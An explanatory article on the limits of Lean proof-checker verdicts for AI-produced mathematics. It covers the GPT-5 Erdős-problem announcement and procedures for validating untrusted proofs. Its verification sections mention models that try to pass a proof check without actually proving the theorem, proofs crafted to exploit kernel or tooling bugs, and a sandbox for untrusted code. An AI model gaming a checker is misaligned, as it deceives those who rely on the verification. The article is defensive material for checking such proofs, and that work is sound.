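# What a proof checker cannot certify about AI-produced mathematics

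## What a proof checker accepts and what its acceptance means

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language as strict as a programming language. Its proof checker, or kernel, tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules. For decades people wrote these proofs themselves, and the work was so slow that few mathematicians took it up. Language models now do much of the writing. Some of their proofs concern questions that mathematicians had not answered, and whoever receives such a proof has to decide what to claim about it.

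When a proof checker accepts a proof, it establishes that the theorem, exactly as stated in the formal language, follows from the axioms. People have to settle by other means whether that theorem answers the question somebody asked, whether it is new, whose ideas went into it and whether it matters.

Many of the new proofs are too long or too numerous for anyone to read. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, fewer than half of them with code for Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had no such code, as Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, another AI company, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. He says a printed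 version would be far too long for any human to check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

### Formal proofs, Lean and Mathlib

A proof in a journal leaves out most of its steps because a trained reader can supply them, whereas a formal proof includes every step. Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A journal author who knows that a = b and b = c writes a = c without comment, but in a formal proof that inference is a separate step justified by a named rule. Someone could in theory check every step by hand, but there are so many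 that software is the only practical way.

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for verifying software, and mathematicians adopted it later. In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib, a separate mathematical library for Lean. According to Hales, it now contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, written by more than 700 contributors. An author who needs a standard inequality cites it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. Authors use its definitions too, so a theorem about prime numbers usually relies on Mathlib's definition of "prime".

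Lean's logic is a type theory, a system in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 4 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking mechanically that an expression has the type its author gave for it. Mathematicians trained in set theory need not worry much about the change of foundations. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a type theory of this kind, and a dialect of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms.

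### From a model's text to an accepted proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  rfl
```

The word `theorem` opens the declaration, and `two_add_two` is a name that the author chooses freely. Lean would accept the same theorem if it were named `riemann_hypothesis`. The formal statement, 2 + 2 = 4, is between the colon and `:=`, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The word `by` means that the author will build the proof with tactics, which are commands that construct proofs. The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation when both sides compute to the same thing.

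The two lines don't specify the type of 2 and 4, so Lean treats them as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). That is harmless here, but *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes what happens when a model leaves out the type while trying to state that 3/2 = 1.5. Division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which can be proved.

A language model writes text like this the way it writes any other text. Some systems write a whole file at once. Others propose one tactic at a time and continue from the remaining goals that Lean returns. In autoformalization, the model translates a paper written for people into Lean. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's autoformalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 produced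 13 million lines in 11 days.

However the text came about, Lean puts it through the same stages, which Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out:

1. The parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Text that breaks Lean's grammar fails here.
2. The elaborator fills in what the author left implicit, such as the type of the numbers, and runs the tactics. Its output is a term: an expression in a much simpler core language, with every step explicit.
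3. The kernel checks the term.

In the example, the elaborator's output is a term that applies the rule "everything equals itself". The kernel first checks that the declaration's name is not already in use and that its statement is a valid one. Then it works out what the term proves and compares that with the declared statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, describes this comparison as the point at which Lean tests the claim that something is a proof. The term for `two_add_two` proves an equation with the same thing on both sides. The kernel computes 2 + 2, gets 4, finds that this equation agrees with the declared one, and accepts the declaration.

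Longer proofs produce larger terms, in which each rule or earlier theorem takes other proofs as its inputs. The kernel checks each part of the term. Where a term uses the rule that a = b and b = c give a = c, the kernel checks that both inputs are proofs of equations and that the left side of the second equation matches the right side of the first. If it finds any mismatch, it rejects the whole term. A rejection shows only that this attempt is not a proof. The statement may still be true, and another attempt may succeed.

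### Why the author need not be reliable

If a faulty tactic or a model produced a term as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would compute 4, compare it with 5 and reject the term, regardless of where it came from. Proof assistants with this design satisfy the de Bruijn criterion. The procedures that search for a proof may be elaborate, but they produce a term in a small core language, so a reader can ignore bugs in the search and rely on the program that checks the term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* concludes from this that tactics need no trust at all.

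A language model is another way to search for proofs, though a far less predictable one. *Automation and Validation* (2025) points out that a model can write an incorrect proof, but the proof assistant will then reject it. A failed attempt wastes only computing time. If the proof is in ordinary prose, a referee has to find the error among pages of plausible argument.

Malicious proofs are harder to guard against than mistaken ones. The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. The kernel applies the same rules to every step, whatever the author's intent, but a malicious author can attack what surrounds the kernel, such as the files in which Lean stores proofs or the way a statement appears on the reader's screen. The manual recommends guarding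 against such attacks with Comparator, a tool that checks an untrusted proof against a formal statement from a trusted file.

The kernel can also be wrong. A release note from Lean (2026) describes a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement. Independent kernels are the main defence, because a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each of them. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of the four has been formally proved to accept no contradictions, assuming set theory contains none.

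Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montréal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this belief is basically an appeal to authority, and that he does not *know* a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He is right that a checker's acceptance gives a reader no understanding of why a theorem holds. But a kernel is an authority unusually open to challenge, since anyone with the skill can write another one and run the proof again. De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community did this with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that the proof passed the checkers they had built.

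### What the verdict depends on

Whether a correctly working kernel accepts a proof depends only on the formal statement, the definitions used in that statement, the permitted axioms (the assumptions that Lean takes as true without proof), and the proof itself, together with the theorems it cites. The date, the author, the existing literature and the question that prompted the work have no effect.

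A proof checker's verdict depends only on the statement, the definitions, the axioms and the proof. If a property of a mathematical result can change while these four stay the same, the checker will accept the result both before and after the change, so nobody can determine that property from the verdict. Improving the kernel would not change this.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how much this leaves open. Given any finite list of primes, Euclid multiplies them together and adds one. Any prime factor of the resulting number is missing from the list, since dividing by a prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. In Lean the theorem can take the form

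```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

which reads: for every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n. Mathlib contains a proof. Someone copies the Lean text of that proof word for word into a new file, puts their own name at the top and runs Lean. The kernel accepts it, and rightly, because the theorem does follow from the axioms. The result is more than two thousand years old, and neither the idea nor the Lean text belongs to the copier.

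If Euclid's argument had never existed and the same person had thought of it last week, the file and the verdict would be the same as before, but the theorem would be new and the person would deserve credit for it. The verdict also doesn't depend on which question the person wanted to answer. The accepted file proves that there are infinitely many primes, but it doesn't settle whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two, which is a much harder problem.

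The debate over the Navier–Stokes proof is of this last sort. OpenAI presented the proof in September 2026 as a solution to one of the seven Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Superinteressante reports that the proof's logic holds but that mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original question. Running Lean again cannot settle the debate, because both sides already accept the result of the check.

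Acceptance by a proof checker does not by itself show that a result is new. If Lean accepts a proof of a famous open problem, it is reasonable to infer that the result is new, but only because mathematicians know from their literature that the problem was open. For an obscure problem, nobody may know whether it was open, so the inference would have no basis.

A checker's verdict also leaves out some properties that depend only on the proof, because the checker can only accept or reject. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib and measured how much of the possible shortening each had achieved by proving repeated pieces once and reusing them. The figure was 31 per cent for OpenAI's proofs and 73 per cent for Mathlib's. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. The kernel accepts correct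 proofs whether or not they reuse repeated pieces, so a reader who cares about the difference has to examine the proofs themselves.

### Five questions to ask of an accepted proof

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics whose authors include Terence Tao, makes the same distinction. In its account, kernel acceptance establishes that one particular formal statement is derivable within a declared logic. Judging the mathematical contribution also requires knowing whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, whether the result was already known, and how the proof was produced. Counting credit and importance as separate questions brings the total to five.

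| Property | Question | What the answer depends on besides the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the formal statement follow from the permitted axioms? | The formal statement, its definitions and the axioms |
| Relevance | Does the formal statement say what the person who posed the question meant? | The original question and the intention behind it |
| Novelty | Is the literature free of any earlier proof of the result? | Everything that mathematicians have published before |
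| Attribution | From which people and works do the result and its ideas come? | The earlier works, and the record of how the proof came about: the model, the prompts, the sources consulted and any human help |
| Significance | How much does the result matter to mathematicians or to those who will use it? | The state of the field and the uses people have for the result |

Relevance comes before novelty because a search for earlier proofs needs a definite result to look for. Attribution comes last because finding an earlier proof often settles much of it. The first widely noticed trouble was over the novelty of solutions to problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website.

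## The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, mostly about whole numbers and finite structures such as networks. He offered prizes for solving some of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). A few of the questions became central problems in their fields, but many others are obscure, and a solution to one of those can easily go unnoticed.

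### What "open" means on Bloom's website

In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, decided to collect Erdős's problems for his own use because he had trouble keeping track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. He put the list online as Erdős Problems, where each problem has a number and a page with its statement and status. Visitors have been able to comment since August 2025. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) counted 1,105 problems on the site at the end of October 2025, 685 of them listed as "open".

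On Bloom's website, "open" means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, whereas mathematicians usually use the word to mean that nobody has solved the problem. In December 2025 the page of one open problem carried a disclaimer from Bloom that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website". He warned that the problem might already be partly or completely solved in literature he was unaware of, and he asked readers to do their own search before putting in serious effort.

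The warning has a practical basis. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He then found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", did not identify the problem. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of the solutions were already years old.

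### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

One evening in October 2025 Sawhney, by then a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the Erdős Problems website and noticed Problem 339. It looked too approachable to still be open, he told Scientific American for its article *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. In the past he would have kept searching Google until he found a reference, but this time he asked ChatGPT.

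Problem 339 concerns bases. A set of whole numbers is a basis of order *r* if every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of at most *r* of its members. The squares are a basis of order 4, because every whole number is the sum of at most four squares. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked about the numbers that are the sum of exactly *r* different members of a basis. With the squares, 30 is such a number, since it equals 1 + 4 + 9 + 16. The number 7 isn't, since the only way to write it as a sum of four squares from the set is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, which uses 1 three times. The question is whether, for any basis, such numbers make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, once *N* is large enough.

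Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest public model, a screenshot of the page for *Problem #339*, and its first answer cited the solution. *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*, by Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne, had settled the question in 2003. Bloom now credits them on the problem's page with proving that the answer is yes.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted the news on X on 11 October. He called the model "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had "solved" the problem (his quotation marks) "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes the post but dates it 12 October. An attentive reader of the post would not have thought that GPT-5 had produced a new proof.

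Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from his academic post to work at OpenAI, and together they gave GPT-5 every problem listed as open. Each prompt contained only a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and a generic instruction to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They sent many queries in parallel and used GPT-5 again to filter the answers.

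On 17 October Sellke wrote on X that, after thousands of queries, he and Sawhney had "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open". These were Problems 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (the second of its two parts), 903, 1043 and 1079. He wrote that for eleven other problems GPT-5 had found "significant partial progress", which they had added to the website. He also said that Erdős's original paper on one of the eleven, Problem 827, contained an error, which two later authors had explained and repaired.

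Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, shared the news with a wider audience. He wrote that the model had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems, which he called "previously unsolved", and had made headway with eleven more. All of them, he added, had been "open for decades". Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* reproduces his post.

"Found solutions" can mean that someone located solutions or worked them out. Sellke's sentence is true if "found" means "located", but Weil's is false on either reading. Nobody can locate a published solution to an unsolved problem, so his readers had to conclude that GPT-5 had worked the solutions out. Weil had turned a statement about Bloom's website into one about the whole mathematical literature. "Open for decades" was also wrong. The list was less than three years old, and Erdős and two co-authors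 published one of the ten, Problem 1043, in 1958, and Christian Pommerenke answered it in 1961.

In *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) quotes Bloom calling Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found references that Bloom had not known about. Bloom wrote that a problem's open status "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, answered "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post and acknowledged the error, saying that he had misunderstood Sellke's post.

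Bubeck had also posted about the ten problems. He deleted the post the next day, saying that people had misunderstood him. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI's earlier claims, wrote in *Erdosgate* that he knew nobody who believed that explanation. Bubeck later published a longer one, writing that his excitement was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about helping researchers to navigate what is already known. His post of 11 October supports him on one point, since it shows that he knew how GPT-5 had "solved" Problem 339, but it also makes his later wording harder to excuse. The Decoder, a news site covering AI, objected that he had used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

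Some of the criticism went too far. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them "as its own". According to Bloom, and to Sawhney and Sellke, GPT-5 returned references to other people's papers. Weil, not the model, presented the solutions as new.

### What GPT-5 had found

On 20 November 2025 Bubeck, Weil, Sellke, Sawhney and ten co-authors released a collection of case studies of GPT-5 in research, which is the source of the count of 1,105 problems. Sawhney and Sellke wrote the two chapters that cover Erdős problems. The ten problems are in the chapter on literature search, where they claim that GPT-5 located "previously published solutions". Problem 848 is in the chapter on new results because GPT-5 supplied a new idea that settled the problem when combined with earlier suggestions from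 three commenters on Bloom's site. Sawhney and Sellke now counted ten cases of partial progress instead of eleven, because they listed Problem 1041 separately as a misprint they had corrected.

The usual way to look for earlier work on Problem 339 would have been to start from its source, a 100-page collection of problems by Erdős and Graham with roughly 700 citations. Only a few of the citing papers could concern this problem, and finding them by hand would take a very long time. Searching older papers for the problem's number would not help, because the number exists only on Bloom's website. Visitors to the site had discussed Problem 339 before Sawhney's query, but none had found the solution. Sawhney and Sellke write that with GPT-5, a mathematician can enter the problem's statement instead of guessing search terms.

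Problem 515 was harder to trace because the 1984 paper that solves it doesn't mention Erdős or his question. Erdős asked whether, for every entire function *f* that isn't a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*(*z*)|<sup>−λ</sup> is finite for every λ > 0. Entire functions are functions of a complex variable *z* that are smooth everywhere, such as polynomials and the exponential function. The paper studies integrals of e<sup>−*F*</sup>, where *F* is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle never exceeds its average around the circle. If *f* is entire, log |*f*| is subharmonic, and so is λ log |*f*|. Substituting λ log |*f*| for *F* turns e<sup>−*F*</sup> into |*f*|<sup>−λ</sup>, the expression in Erdős's question.

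Wherever *f* is zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the 1984 result applies only if its definition of "subharmonic" permits such points. Sawhney and Sellke read the paper closely and confirmed that it does, and GPT-5 helped by pointing out the passages that made the intended definition clear. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

For Problem 750, one of the cases of partial progress, the reference didn't contain the required statement. The problem asks for a graph, a network of points and links, that cannot be coloured with finitely many colours so that linked points always differ. Any *m* of its points must also include almost *m*/2 with no links between them. The reference, a 1982 paper, constructs graphs in which almost all of any *m* points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group has at least half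 of those points, and so almost *m*/2. This last step is easy, but the paper doesn't include it, and GPT-5 supplied it without being asked.

Pommerenke's answer to Problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems. Even the review of his paper in MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews, does not mention it. Most of the work is in an earlier paper he published in German in 1959. GPT-5 translated and explained the proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them.

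These cases show that "literature search" understates part of the work, because it takes some mathematics to recognise that a theorem about subharmonic functions answers a question about entire functions. The credit for the theorem still belongs to the people who published it in 1984.

### Why a formal check would not have helped

Nobody used a proof checker in the episode. The solutions were correct, so if OpenAI had translated all ten into Lean, the kernel would have accepted them, but Weil's announcement would still have been false.

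For Problem 339, for example, Lean would have checked the 2003 proof against the question that Erdős and Graham asked. The proof was valid and answered the right question, but it was 22 years old when Weil called the problem previously unsolved. His post also credited GPT-5 without naming any of the mathematicians who had written the solutions. A formal check might even have done harm, because readers who saw that Lean had verified all ten solutions could easily have assumed it had also verified that the problems had been unsolved.

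Checking the announcement required no software or literature search, because GPT-5 had returned a reference for every problem. Opening any of the ten papers would have shown that the solution was not new. Later cases, such as Problems 333 and 397, were harder to check because the models wrote the proofs themselves without citing a reference, and the older solutions were found only afterwards.

### The case for the finds

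Bloom objected only to how the work was described. In the same exchange, he wrote that GPT-5's ability to search the literature "is already useful and impressive enough" without being described as something else. The work made his site more accurate, which can spare mathematicians weeks spent on those ten problems in the belief that they are unsolved. This is useful because many of Erdős's questions are scattered across old papers, and their solutions are scattered too.

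Scientific American reported that by early 2026 AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, most of them through literature searches of this kind. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that it is a mistake to call such a model "just a search engine", because once or twice it had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

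There is less evidence that the method works well than the successes suggest. Sawhney and Sellke report that the references were generally accurate and easy to verify, and that GPT-5 never falsely reported finding a correct one, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. They give no error rate, and Sellke worked for the company that makes the model. This matters little for the ten solutions, because anyone can look up the papers, but it matters more for the roughly 700 problems they gave GPT-5, because a search that finds nothing leaves no paper to check.

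Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others soon began to record on the website when GPT-5 or another model had searched for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call these reports a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the published literature. The certificate is soft because a model can miss a paper. Elsewhere in the same collection, two computer scientists report that GPT-5 gave them a proof that Noga Alon had already published, but did not mention him. GPT-5 Pro named his paper only when someone put the question to it afresh.

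## Confirming what the checker accepted

Unlike the ten solutions of October 2025, a proof that a model wrote itself usually comes as a folder of Lean files and a claim that Lean accepts them. The recipient has to confirm that claim before asking whether the result is new.

Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks for validating proofs. For a proof from an untrusted source, these amount to five tasks: rebuild the project from its source files, look for unfinished steps, list the axioms, compare the theorem with a formal statement that the recipient holds separately, and replay the proof through the kernel. Comparator does all five in one run. It still helps to know what each task catches, because an author who writes "verified in Lean" may have done only one of them.

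### Rebuilding the project

Lean compiles each source file into an `.olean` file, which stores the finished definitions and proofs. A project may come with these files, and nothing guarantees that they match the source. The recipient should discard them and run Lean's build command, `lake build`, on the source alone. In an editor, blue double check marks then appear beside each theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted.

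Building a project also runs its author's code. A Lean file can define new tactics, which are programs and can do anything a program can, including changing other files on the computer. According to the Lean manual, a determined attacker's library can compromise the machine that builds it, after which no further check can be trusted. It is therefore safer to build an untrusted project on an isolated machine, using as few of the author's files as possible. LeanEval, a benchmark run by the organisation that develops Lean, copies only the submitted proof files into a clean workspace and ignores the rest of the submission, including the build settings.

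### Unfinished steps and axioms

Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`. This is useful while work is in progress, because the author can state a lemma, use it, and prove it later. Here the first theorem is false and has no proof, and the second relies on it:

```
theorem step : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry

theorem result : 5 = 2 + 2 := by
  exact step.symm

#print axioms result
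```

Lean prints a warning at `step`, but `result` gets its blue check marks because its own proof has no gap. In a project with thousands of lemmas, the gap could be many files away from the theorem that matters. The `#print axioms` command in the last line of the example reveals the gap by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through the theorems it cites. Lean treats each `sorry` as a use of an axiom called `sorryAx`. Checking the axioms works better than searching the text for "sorry", since the word may occur in a comment or in a lemma that the theorem never uses.

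| Entry in the list | Meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal | Accept it |
| `Quot.sound` | Objects that a definition groups together, such as 1/2 and 2/4, become equal | Accept it |
| `Classical.choice` | If a type has at least one member, a proof may pick one without a rule for choosing | Accept it |
| `sorryAx` | Some step is unfinished | Treat the theorem as unproved |
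| `Lean.trustCompiler`, or an axiom for a single computation | Compiled code did a calculation that the kernel did not repeat | Ask for a proof without it, or state the dependence |
| Any other name | The author declared an assumption | Read it and find out whether anyone has proved it |

Lean's standard axioms are `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. The manual calls them benign, and Mathlib uses them throughout. Together they imply that every statement is either true or false, which ordinary proofs by contradiction assume.

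Any other axiom needs a justification, because the kernel doesn't check whether axioms are true. If an author declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom, Lean will accept a proof of any statement, since a contradiction implies everything. An author can also declare as an axiom the step they could not prove. *A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) describes a claimed solution to that problem, announced in January 2026 and later withdrawn. The argument needed a chain of overlapping intervals to continue forever. Terence Tao pointed out that this was unproven and probably false, and the accompanying Lean code had declared it as an axiom.

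Axioms for compiled calculations are a milder case. Some proofs need so much arithmetic that the author has Lean compile the calculation and trust the answer, which is much faster than computing it in the kernel. According to the manual, this is generally trustworthy inside Lean's own tactics. Elsewhere, it can produce an invalid proof if the compiled code and the kernel would give different answers. Comparator and the simpler lean4checker cannot check such proofs because they have no access to the compiler.

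Lean4checker runs stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches faults in how Lean tracked what the kernel had already checked. It assumes that the compiled files are properly formatted, so it protects against bugs and simple tricks more than against a skilled attacker. Models sometimes try to pass a check without proving the theorem, and Kudryashov and Rute (2025) discuss a case from the AI company DeepSeek that would have passed lean4checker too.

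### Comparator step by step

Comparator works with two files. The recipient writes the challenge, which contains the formal statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. For Euclid's theorem it could be:

```
import Mathlib

theorem infinitely_many_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  sorry
```

The author supplies the solution, a file that states the same theorem and proves it. A short settings file names the theorem and the permitted axioms, normally the standard three. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, the program then goes through these steps:

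1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can read files but can write to only a few places.
2. It exports the compiled challenge to a simple data format, again in a sandbox.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the two exports. The theorem's statement must be the same in both, and so must every definition that the statement uses.
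5. It collects the axioms behind the solution's proof and rejects the solution if any of them is not on the permitted list.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel. The recipient can also switch on nanoda, an independent checker written in the programming language Rust.

Comparator uses the exports to avoid loading compiled files itself, because a sophisticated attacker could craft one that attacks whatever program loads it.

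Step 4 has to include definitions because `Nat.Prime p` means "p is prime" only while `Nat.Prime` has Mathlib's definition. Lemmas used only in the proof need no comparison, since the kernel checks them, and this can leave the recipient much less to compare. In a Lean project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, Yanahama and Sannai found that only 14 of the 227 project declarations behind the main theorem could affect its meaning. In a cryptography project consisting mostly of definitions, nearly three-quarters of the declarations could affect the meaning on average.

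If all the steps succeed, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, it uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts it. This assumes the recipient has not already compiled the solution on the same computer, because a malicious file could have altered the challenge. Anyone opening an untrusted project in an editor should run Comparator first or use a different machine.

The challenge must also come from someone other than the author of the proof. If a model writes both files, a match shows only that the model was consistent. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that separates these roles when translating research papers into Lean. People specify the target theorems, and an agent without edit permission compares each formal target with the specified one before other agents start on the proofs. The system proved seven target theorems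 from two papers on Erdős problems without any `sorry`. That result covers only those targets and the lemmas behind them, so any other statement in the papers needs its own check.

Some challenges leave a definition blank as well as the proof, for example when the task is to find an unknown number. Comparator can check that the submitted number satisfies the theorem, but a submitter might fill the blank with the problem's description of the number, which is correct but uninformative. Reservoir's page therefore requires a further check of such answers, possibly by a person.

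### What remains trusted

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, accepts solutions only through Comparator. They write that this check still requires trusting the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. The manual adds the soundness of Lean's logic and the recipient's own statement in the challenge file, which may contain a mistake or not mean what it appears to mean.

The kernel bug described earlier was one of two that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar discovered it, and according to Lean's release note, Comparator gave no protection against it. Nanoda did not have the same fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the kernel's bug together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers have also fixed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the other kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6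 Sol, an OpenAI model. An attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, so checks with Comparator were unaffected.

A second kernel therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. Developers keep looking for such faults. Lean Kernel Arena offers a public set of 140 good and 97 bad proofs for testing checkers. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that an effort to verify a checker written in Lean itself uncovered a soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The recipient should use a current version of Lean, switch on nanoda and record the version numbers with the result.

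Landrun, the program that provides the sandbox, has a known vulnerability too. Reservoir's instructions include an extra restriction to guard against it until a fix arrives in Linux 7.1. Landrun also relies on the operating system and the hardware.

This matters most when the author has a motive to cheat, such as a large prize. Triggering the July bugs took a program written to exploit them, and an honest mistake is very unlikely to get past Comparator.

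### When "verified in Lean" covers less than the paper

Comparator's result applies to the theorems named in its settings file. A paper usually claims more than its formal theorems, and sometimes a formal theorem has a condition that the paper's headline leaves out.

Erdős Problem 306 asks whether every positive fraction whose denominator has no repeated prime factor is a sum of different fractions 1/n, where each n is a product of two different primes. For example, 1/3 = 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/15. Li (2026), in *Unit Fractions with Semiprime Denominators*, proves that the answer is yes. The proof needs a guarantee that there are plenty of primes between x/2 and x, and Li takes it from Ramanujan, who proved that

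θ(x) − θ(x/2) > x/6 − 3√x for all x > 300,

where θ(x) is the sum of the logarithms of the primes up to x. Li's Lean version has about 3,000 lines and proves everything except this inequality. The main theorem takes it as a hypothesis, and its name, `erdos_306_of_ramanujan`, makes that plain.

The theorem contains no `sorry`, and `#print axioms` lists only the standard three. A recipient who stopped there would take the formal result to be unconditional. An earlier Lean proof of the same theorem, by Tang, is also conditional, but there the condition is visible in the axiom list, because Tang declared two published estimates about primes as axioms. In outline, the two approaches look like this:

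```
-- the assumption is an axiom
axiom estimate : PrimeEstimate
theorem version_a : Erdos306 := ...

-- the assumption is a hypothesis
theorem version_b (h : PrimeEstimate) : Erdos306 := ...
```

The command `#print axioms` lists `estimate` for `version_a` but not for `version_b`, where the assumption is part of the statement. The recipient therefore has to read both the axiom list and the full statement. Comparator automates both checks. If the challenge states the theorem without that assumption and permits only the standard axioms, `version_a` fails the axiom check and `version_b` fails the comparison of statements.

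The proof assumes Ramanujan's inequality, but this gives little reason to doubt the answer to Problem 306, because the inequality is a proved theorem. The remaining risk is an error in translating the inequality into Lean. If the Lean version is slightly stronger than the published one, it may be false, and a theorem with a false hypothesis establishes nothing. Lean has verified only that a positive answer to Problem 306 follows from Ramanujan's inequality. Li makes the same qualification in the abstract, describing the proof as formalised "apart from a cited inequality of Ramanujan".

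In other papers the main result is unconditional but some of its consequences are conditional. Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, compares two ways of describing a text briefly. One copies earlier letters from evenly spaced positions, and the other interleaves smaller pieces letter by letter. For a text of length n, the shortest description by copying is at most 2n<sup>1/4</sup> times as long as the shortest by interleaving, and Mayer proves that the exponent 1/4 cannot be lowered. Every numbered definition, statement and proof step of the paper's own argument has a Lean version that uses only the standard axioms.

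Mayer formalised only a few of the results that the paper cites from other people. Formal deductions that use other cited comparisons between measures take those comparisons as hypotheses. Some comparisons in one appendix remark also rest on cited results and lie outside the formal verification. In places, the formal statements differ in form from the printed ones, for example by giving explicit constants where the text uses O-notation. It is fair to summarise what Mayer reports as "Lean has verified that the best exponent is 1/4", but "Lean has verified the paper" goes too far.

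The theorem for Problem 647 has no hidden condition but answers only part of the question. The problem asks whether there is any n greater than 24 such that m + τ(m) ≤ n + 2 for every m below n, where τ(m) is the number of divisors of m. The number 24 has eight divisors, and 24 + 8 = 32 is larger than n + 2 for every n from 25 to 29, so 24 rules out those values. Similarly, 28 rules out 29 to 31, and 30 rules out 31 to 35. Mian and Siddique used a computer program to extend this chain to 6,685,922 numbers, which together rule out every n up to a billion. The kernel then checked each link by recomputing a lower bound on the number of divisors, so nobody has to trust the program that found the chain.

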